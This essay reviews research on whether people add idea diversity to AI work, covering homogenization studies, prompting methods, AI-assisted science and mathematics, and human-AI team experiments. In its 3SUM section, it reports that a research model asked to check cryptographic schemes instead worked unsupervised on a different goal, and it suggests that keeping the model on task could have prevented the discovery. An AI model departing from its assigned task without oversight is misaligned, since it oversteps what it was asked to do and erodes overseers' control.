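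Researchers can test a human strategy without the human if it is written as a recipe. They can run the recipe on new proteins against a standard algorithm, or against copies of the recipe with randomly altered steps, and give each the same computing time. The Quantum Moves group also turned its players' strategies into an algorithm. Grønlund compared that algorithm with standard methods that used nothing from the players, and all the standard methods beat it.

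## The variety of human and AI ideas

At Haverford, a random number could replace a chemist's decision because acidity and quantity vary along a scale, but drawing words at random can't produce a usable business plan. When a language model generates the ideas, the simpler alternatives to a human contributor are making the model's word choice more random, changing its instructions, or adding a second model. People add useful diversity only if the model's ideas are too similar and none of these alternatives would work as well.

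### Measuring the variety of texts

Most studies use embeddings to compare texts. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Two answers to the same question usually score high on this scale even if they have little else in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, against about 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that both texts are on the same topic.

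Embeddings also vary with wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective number of dimensions spanned by the embeddings rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Counting distinct ideas avoids that problem but requires a rule for texts that contain several. When 15 recent models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their 750 answers used a river. The variety across all the answers was equivalent to 6.2 equally common metaphors, compared with 1.9 among the answers that gave only one metaphor. Much of the apparent variety came from a few models that offered several metaphors in one answer.

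The share of ideas that are unique also depends on the size of the group. Suppose everyone picks independently from the same 18 equally likely ideas. About 60% of the ideas will be unique in a group of 10, but only 6% in a group of 50.

Researchers can also ask people to rate how novel each idea is. A rater who sees one idea at a time doesn't know how many near-copies are in the pool, so if ten people submit the same unusual idea, all ten submissions may get high ratings.

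### One person's ideas and a group's

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. The table compares the writers who could ask for ideas with those who worked alone.

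| Help available | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

Raters judged the individual aided stories more novel, but the stories were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, unaided stories covered a range of 8.1 points, and similarity rose by about a tenth of that range. The benefit went mostly to the writers who had scored lowest on a test of verbal creativity, and the best writers gained little.

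GPT-4's ideas probably made the stories more alike because the ideas were similar. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having a model write 300 plots as ten different characters. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI set-up rather than a limit of the technology.

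Each person's ideas can become more varied while the group's become less varied. Suppose 50 people each think of two ideas, and no two people think of the same one. The group has 100 ideas. If they each ask a chatbot instead and all get the same ten ideas, each person's total rises from two to ten, but the group's falls from 100 to ten.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch's *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025) found a much larger effect across a group. It reanalysed experiments in which Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, so the data don't measure how varied one person's ideas are. Axios' *Study* (2025) reported that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and that nine users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today reported that people who worked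 without AI produced entirely unique ideas.

A standard way to estimate the chance that the next idea will be new is to take the share of ideas in the sample that occur only once. By this estimate, one more ChatGPT user would have added a new idea about 6% of the time, and one more person working without ChatGPT would have done so almost every time.

This is good evidence that people had ideas the chatbot rarely produced, but weaker evidence that those ideas were worth having. In the original experiments, raters had found the ChatGPT users' ideas more original and useful on average, and a count of unique ideas can't show whether any of the extra ones were better than the chatbot's best. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's.

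### A crowd against GPT-4

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future*, compared people's ideas with GPT-4's. They held an open contest for business ideas that cut waste by reusing resources, and received 125 eligible entries. They then gave GPT-4 the same brief, sometimes asking it to respond as a particular kind of expert. GPT-4 wrote each solution separately in some runs and one after another in others, with an instruction in the latter to make each solution different from the last.

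Then 300 online raters judged 54 of the human solutions and 180 of GPT-4's without knowing which were which. The raters had passed a screening for interest in the subject and for either work experience or basic knowledge, but they were not experts. Boussioux and colleagues give these averages in a 2023 draft.

| Source | Novelty | Standard deviation of novelty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.50 | 0.51 | 3.35 |
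| GPT-4, separate runs | 3.30 | 0.39 | 3.51 |
| GPT-4, told to differ | 3.47 | 0.34 | 3.53 |

The instruction to differ almost closed the gap in average novelty between GPT-4's ideas and people's, but it did not widen the spread. GPT-4's ideas still received the highest novelty rating less often than people's did, by 5.9 percentage points with the instruction and 8.8 without it.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the most novel of 54 human solutions should score about 4.7, and GPT-4, whose scores vary less, would need roughly 3,000 solutions to match it. Generating those at 3.7 cents each would cost about $110. But the study paid its raters about $24 per solution assessed, so finding the best of the 3,000 the same way would cost around $70,000. Matching the most novel human solution by generating more AI solutions is therefore cheap only if evaluating them is also cheap.

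Companies want ideas that are valuable as well as novel. In a 2024 talk, *Generative AI & Creative Problem Solving*, Boussioux reported a combined score of novelty multiplied by value. People's solutions got a top combined score in about 3.8% of ratings and GPT-4's in about 3.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The people supplied more unusual ideas, but apparently not more ideas that were both unusual and valuable. "Value" here means the value raters expected, since no one yet knew which businesses would work.

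Measured by text embeddings, GPT-4's solutions were on average about twice as far from people's solutions as from one another. Some of that distance could come from differences in writing style. The two sets of solutions covered a similar range of industries.

### Whether a second model would help

A second model can supply variety only if it has different ideas from the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own answers was above 0.8.

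Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two models from the Qwen family, which share a developer, gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed some of this evidence and found that it overstates how much models converge. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs of model answers did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The lower similarities between models, around 0.71, are close to what two different ideas would score. Some models may therefore add much more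 variety than others when used as a second model. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that no one model gives the most varied answers to every request.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models do. Without human answers to the same requests, we can't tell whether the models have fewer ideas than people or share a human tendency to give the same answers.

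### How human raters narrow a model

Human raters may cause part of the narrowing. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that human raters prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters favour familiar text, and that this later training therefore pushes the model towards its most typical answers.

They write the reward for an answer *y* as its real quality plus a bonus for being typical:

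*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log π(*y*)

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, and α measures the raters' taste for the familiar. Training raises the reward but charges a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the base model. The trained model's probability of giving the answer is then proportional to

π(*y*)^γ × exp(*q*(*y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The Diplomacy program Diplodocus used the same formula to stay close to human play, but without raising the starting probabilities to the power γ. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, γ is 5, and the trained model tells the first joke 88% of the time, so the raters' slight preference for the familiar has removed much of the variety without improving the jokes.

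Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference could be for real quality, because typical answers may also have been clearer or better organised, which correctness scores don't measure.

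Variety fell sharply during the training of Tulu, an open family of models whose developers released a version from each stage. The average difference between its poems, stories or jokes, measured by embeddings, fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training. Part of that fall came at the previous stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers, so raters' preferences can't explain all of it.

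*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model's answers either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. In Shypula and colleagues' programming experiment, preference-trained models produced more distinct working programs than base models. Reduced variety matters most for tasks with many equally good answers, where a model's choice depends on how typical each answer is.

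### What a change of prompt recovers

A model asked for a joke tends to give the same one every time. If it is asked for five jokes with a probability for each, it has to produce a list, and a list usually contains different jokes. Zhang and colleagues call this prompting method verbalized sampling. It brought Tulu's score back up to about 15%, two-thirds of the base model's level, without any retraining.

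Much of the benefit came from asking for several answers at once. The table gives the average difference between answers, measured first by embeddings and then by human ratings from 1 to 4. All three methods produced the same total number of answers.

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
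| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

When variety was measured with embeddings, a plain list gave 59% to 89% of the improvement. People saw almost no change in the stories until the model also gave probabilities, another sign that embeddings can detect variety that readers don't notice. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that adding probabilities did no better than asking the model for all the answers it could give.

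Choosing words more randomly was less effective. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on poems, it increased variety but generally lowered quality, and verbalized sampling gave a better balance. Jiang and colleagues tried a method that allows more randomness while screening out unlikely words, and 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the method's inventors had no good evidence that it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

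Prompting can recover only what the model already contains. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give probabilities along with the US states it named, its answers moved much closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The recovered variety therefore came from what people had put into the training text. Someone who knows something nobody has written down could still add an idea that no prompt would produce.

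### Adding human ideas to the pool

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) comes closest to testing what human ideas add to a model's work. Hosanagar and Ahn had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then, on a second day, another with ChatGPT 3.5. One group could only accept or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Another group came up with the idea and the outline before the AI wrote the story. A third worked with the AI throughout.

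The group that could only accept or reject produced the least varied stories, both in genre and as measured by embeddings. Its stories were also worse, with overall quality changing by 0.43 points less between the two days, on a seven-point scale, than for students who worked with the AI throughout. Students who supplied only the idea and outline fell between the two groups, and their quality scores did not differ significantly from either.

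Starting from human ideas made the collection of stories more varied, apparently without lowering its quality. But the experiment had no comparison group with random starting points. If a program had put a random genre, setting and main character into each prompt, the stories might have varied just as much. A second model could also have written the outlines.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Moon, Green and Kushlev, 2026) reports three studies of how much variety each new essay adds to a collection. An essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety as an essay by GPT-4.

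Meincke and Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that teams should vary their prompts, consider starting with their own ideas, and try about five models. They don't rank these methods, and the experiments described here don't show which works best. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and people, and for mainly showing that variety can fall.

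A researcher could rank sources of additional ideas by starting with 100 of a model's ideas and adding 20 more from people, from the same model with varied prompts or more randomness, or from other models. Raters who didn't know the sources would then judge whether the best idea had improved.

People would also have to come up with the human ideas themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which online workers answered three of the requests, but they dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

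## AI-assisted science

Writers who could ask GPT-4 for ideas produced stories that raters judged better but more alike. Scientists' work may also become more alike when they adopt AI tools, even though they choose their own questions and mostly use the tools to analyse data. Researchers can use published papers to check whether research that uses AI covers a narrower range of topics.

### The topics that scientists choose

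Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. When checked against a sample labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Many of the flagged papers used older techniques, such as support vector machines, rather than language models.

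The researchers measured breadth with text embeddings. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a field, averaged their embeddings, and recorded the distance from that average to the farthest paper. They did the same with 1,000 other papers and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

| Measure | AI papers compared with others |
|---|---|
| Breadth of topics | 4.63% smaller |
| Citations per year | 98.7% higher |
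| Breadth of the later papers that cite each paper | 3.46% larger |
| How often those later papers cite one another | 22% lower |

AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. As with the stories, individuals seem to gain while the work as a whole becomes less varied.

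The breadth measure depends entirely on the farthest paper in each sample. A thousand papers on one topic would count as broad if one stray paper lay far enough away. However, Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly the papers were spread over the space of topics, and the AI papers were more concentrated on that measure too.

Whether AI narrowed anything is less clear. Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI in a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, but rose with the amount of data available. Suppose a field has 100 topics and only 20 have enough data for AI. AI papers can then cover at most 20 topics, while other papers can cover all 100. The AI papers will look narrow even if no scientist has changed topic and the field as a whole is as broad as before. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. A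 stronger test would follow the same scientists before and after they started using AI, or compare similar fields that gained large datasets at different times.

They also argue that AI leads to more duplicated work. Among papers that cited the same earlier work, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were 77% closer in topic than the closest pairs that did. But their sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation as pairs with one, and the closest pair in a larger sample will usually be closer. The lower rate of citation between follow-on papers is better evidence that scientists are concentrating on the same results without building on one another's work.

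People directed nearly all of this research, but it still concentrated on data-rich topics. Scientists who choose their own questions respond to the same data and rewards, so their choices can be as alike as a single program's. Individual papers may still be more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty. Professional Go changed in a similar way after AlphaGo. Games departed from earlier ones after fewer moves, but players used fewer kinds of corner sequence.

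### Looking where scientists do not

If scientists concentrate on the same topics, a program could use the record of what they study to search elsewhere. Sourati and Evans (2023) built such a program in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, starting from an old idea of the information scientist Don Swanson. Some papers had linked Raynaud's disorder, which affects circulation, to thicker blood, and others had reported that fish oil thins blood. Swanson connected the two findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment. Researchers in either field were unlikely to make this connection because nobody worked in both.

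The program builds a network from published papers, linking each paper's authors to the materials and properties it mentions. It then takes random walks through the network:

1. It starts from a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity.
2. It picks a random paper that mentions the property.
3. It picks a random author or material from that paper.
4. It picks another paper with the same author or material, and continues in the same way.

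If the walks often reach a certain material, some scientist could probably connect it with the property. Sourati and Evans gave the program only papers from before 2001 and had it name 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. By 2018, its predictions had come true about twice as often, on average, as those of a program that used only the text of the papers. They also had it predict treatments for COVID-19 from earlier research. Within a year, 36% and 38% of the drugs picked by two versions of the program had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% of those picked by the text-only program. A drug can enter a trial and fail, so these figures measure how well the program predicted what scientists would try.

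Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to find materials that scientists were unlikely to think of. They scored each material by its scientific plausibility and its distance from the people who studied the property, with a number β setting the balance. At β = −1, the program picks the materials those scientists are most likely to think of. At 0 it uses plausibility alone, and at 1 it picks the most distant materials regardless of plausibility. As β rose above 0, scientists were much less likely to have published the suggestions later, but the suggestions' average theoretical merit held up until β reached about 0.4. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3. For some properties, the suggestions scored higher than the materials that scientists had actually discovered.

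This is evidence that human researchers leave good options unexplored, and that a machine can supply variety that people lack. The evidence that those options are good is indirect, because the merit scores came from physical calculations and databases of protein interactions rather than from experiments on the suggested materials. A program that chose at random among equally plausible materials would also often avoid the ones that most researchers study. A laboratory could test both sets of suggestions to find out whether mapping researchers' attention is useful.

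### What people supplied in AI-led mathematics

AI systems now do much of the searching in some mathematical research. A person can still change where the system searches by supplying the question, suggesting an approach, or choosing which lines of work to continue. Someone who only explains the result afterwards does not affect the search.

In AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, people supplied the problems, the scores and some hints, but the system chose some of the approach itself. Georgiev and colleagues report that, in its search over programs, it often developed different search strategies for different phases of the same problem.

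Human input was smaller in a result from October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had similarly assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

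A research model at the AI company Anthropic found the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve cryptographic schemes that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster way to solve the problem, producing 16 million tokens with no human input during the session. A supervisor who kept the model on task might have prevented the discovery.

The algorithm speeds up a known method of multiplying matrices by skipping every branch of the calculation that contributes nothing to the entries it needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading experts, had tried similar approaches using other algebraic identities, without success. The model used an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981.

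The researchers then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and turned it into a data structure that can answer questions one at a time. They also replaced one of the model's steps with known reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. Computer scientists had spent decades developing these reductions, mostly to show that problems were hard. Here, the reductions turned one new algorithm into faster methods for many problems. The result depended on earlier human work, but the model could draw on much of that work without a person taking part in the search.

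### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what the staff did:

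- They heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones.
- They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
- About 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
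- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and had received such insights. It produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

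The staff first made the search more varied and then concentrated it on the most promising problem. Both steps could have helped, but OpenAI reports no run without them. Since Codex collected the insights, a program might also have been able to decide when and where to send them. A useful control would pass the same number of insights between randomly chosen groups.

The rumour was also a form of human input. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used AI to solve related problems but not a Millennium problem. The rumour was therefore inaccurate, but it led OpenAI to start a successful search. Willison (2026) asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now prompt a company to spend millions of dollars to find one first. Such knowledge can persuade people that the search is worth the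 cost, even though it doesn't suggest an approach.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown. The two mathematicians instead used pencil-and-paper analysis to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows. By 2023 they had shown that a frictionless fluid could break down if the force pushing it was irregular. The Millennium problem required a smooth force, and the AI systems helped close that gap.

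This is one of the better examples of human diversity helping AI-led research. Two people had taken an approach that most of their colleagues had not, and it led to the solution. They contributed through work published years before the agents started and did not steer the search. A model that learned only from the most popular approaches might have missed theirs.

### Other results from 2026

People also chose the question in other cases. In July, Alpöge used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki warned that the result had taken more than a one-line prompt, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

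In a separate project, a research version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The model made significant progress on a related question but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic describes that progress as an unintended by-product of the original request. According to the log in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, one of several agents wrote out the whole argument after 37 minutes of near-silence. The agent's list of reasons to doubt the argument began with "Too strong to be new", and the model coordinating the work responded, "my prior is that it's wrong".

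Selecting ideas by this first reaction would have discarded the best one in the search. Human experts might have reacted the same way, since a surprising proof from an AI agent is usually wrong. Lean is a much better selector for mathematics because it can check a proof however unlikely it seems. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the argument, while Claude and another employee produced a version that Lean could check.

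Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. He had worked on it with Claude, and the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That suggests he contributed more earlier, perhaps when the choice of approach mattered most, but one participant's recollection is a poor measure of how much he contributed.

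### The missing comparison

Case reports can't show what would have happened without human guidance. Suppose people guide 95 of every 100 serious attempts on famous problems. Even if their guidance made no difference, about 95% of the successes would come from guided attempts, and each would seem to show the value of human insight.

An unguided success can lead us to underestimate the value of human input. The model that refuted the 3SUM assumption worked alone, but we don't know how many other unguided sessions failed on problems of similar difficulty, or whether an expert could have led the model to the same algorithm with a tenth of the tokens.

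Repeating the largest projects would be too expensive. Quanta Magazine quotes an estimate of several million dollars for the computing in OpenAI's project, so 65 runs with guidance and 65 without would cost hundreds of millions. Smaller problems would be affordable, and researchers can save the state of AI agents and restart them from the same point, which they can't do with human teams. A researcher could save a group of agents just before a person sends them advice, then continue many times from that point with that advice, with no advice, with advice from another model, or with an insight taken at random from another group. Comparing these runs would show what the person's advice added.

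### Experiments with research agents

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a system that can run with or without human feedback. Its language-model agents review the literature, carry out experiments and write a report. A person supplies the research idea either way. In "co-pilot" mode, a person also reviews the work after each stage and either lets the agents continue or gives them written notes and has them repeat the stage. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the same system, says this feedback can improve research quality.

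The feedback gives the agents a second attempt as well as advice, so a fair control would let them repeat the same stages without notes, or with notes from a different model. Better quality also doesn't necessarily mean more variety. In an example from the system's documentation, a reviewer asks for a missing paper or a particular technique. Such requests could make a report more complete but also closer to what the reviewer already expected.

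Variety seems to help research agents. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Audran-Reiss and colleagues found in 2025 that agents with more diverse ideas did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks. The agents came up with those ideas themselves, so a developer who wants more variety could try changing the agents before adding human input. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that using more agents, giving them more varied roles and letting them talk for longer each made their research ideas more diverse. However, only GPT-4 judged the ideas' quality, and it may favour the kind of proposal that language models write.

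*Ground, Iterate, Trace* tested another method, in which an agent builds proposals by rearranging a map of concepts from earlier papers. Its proposals used more novel methods than those from a single prompt or from The AI Scientist, a system that automates the whole research process. When run on GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist produced the least original ideas in the comparison, but they were among the easiest to carry out.

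People may add the most variety by choosing the problem. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), product ideas scored 0.739 for diversity when a person picked the problem and AI proposed the solution, compared with 0.575 when an agent refined its own ideas twice. People working without AI still had the most varied ideas. A program that drew problems at random from a long list might have added as much variety as the person did.

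Choosing a good problem also requires judging which questions are worth asking, and that is harder to test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of research agents are too narrow because they use tasks where success is easy to verify. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible is one such task. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that people made some of the deepest improvements, including a new training method that cut the time by 21%, while contributors credited AI systems with helping on four recent ones. The contest records improvements but not failed attempts, so it can't show whose ideas were more likely to work.

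*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a harder test. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The study also had no arm in which a person advised the agents, so we can't tell whether a few hints would have been enough or whether people would have had to do most of the thinking. The graders knew their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. The choice of questions also favoured people. The researchers picked high-quality papers, so human teams had already made progress on both questions, and a question that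 its human team had failed to answer would have been unlikely to enter the test.

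## Forecasting, diagnosis and military planning

The test of AI agents on unpublished research used only two papers. Researchers have run far more experiments on smaller judgments, such as reading a scan or spotting a fake review. Pooling the results of those experiments gives a better idea of how often a person improves on an AI system.

### The pooled experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each of the 370 results they extracted as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

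| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. The second comparison is demanding because the better partner is identified with hindsight. The figure for creation tasks, such as writing text, comes from only 34 results, and the true value could be zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant.

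A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI; with photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would have scored 64% and 77%. People therefore chose better than chance in both tasks, but with the reviews they would have done better by always following the AI.

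Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give exact conditions for a human-AI team to be more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. If the team always accepts an answer that the human and the AI agree on, its accuracy exceeds the AI's by the share of cases in which it rightly overrules the AI minus the share in which it wrongly does so. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much stronger AI leads people to correct fewer of its mistakes.

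The 2024 figures are weak evidence about current AI. Of the 370 results, 198 involved deep learning, 107 involved simpler models, and in 65 the "AI" was a simulation run by the researchers. With deep learning, the teams did about as well as the better partner (−0.02).

Newer studies of generative AI show similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 420 papers. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without eight outliers. Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is tentative because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

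Some human-AI teams outperform a capable model working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o by itself. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. But someone who questions a model repeatedly also makes it do more computation, so a fair control would have a program ask the model the same number of follow-up questions.

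### Who settles a disagreement

In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person accepted or rejected it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, including medical images, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

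| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person with AI advice | Second person breaking the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was correct. The AI was right in most disagreements, so this caused more errors than it prevented. Disagreements where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong made up 13%. People with advice therefore overruled the AI wrongly in about 14% of all cases and rightly in about 10%, which would put them 3 or 4 points below the AI alone. The tiebreakers overruled it wrongly and rightly in about 6% of cases each, which would leave them level with the AI.

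These are averages across datasets, and in some datasets the teams beat the AI. But the better method also used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A second AI would have been a cheaper tiebreaker, but whether it would have worked as well depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Doctors and language models

A program can also combine the answers, so that nobody has to decide whom to trust. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written case descriptions, 40,762 responses from physicians, and five language models from 2023 and 2024. Each physician or model gave up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood. The first earned one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The program multiplied the points by a weight based on accuracy in other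 cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis.

Suppose a model with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points and the clot gets 1.75, so the clot comes first even though the higher-weighted model ranked pneumonia above it. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, independent mistakes rarely coincide, so a diagnosis that appears on both lists is likely to be right.

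Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician improved every model. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding physicians also improved the group of all five models, which is some of the best evidence that people can add something that several models together lack.

Combining models also helped, and the group of five usually did at least as well as its best member. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that three models together listed the right diagnosis in their top five in 75.3% of cases, compared with an average of 59.0% for single models. A team with one model could therefore get part of the benefit by adding a second.

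Zöller and colleagues say the gains they measured are probably an upper bound for real clinics. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded many easy ones. The gain from adding a physician was smallest for the best model, which suggests it would be even smaller with today's models.

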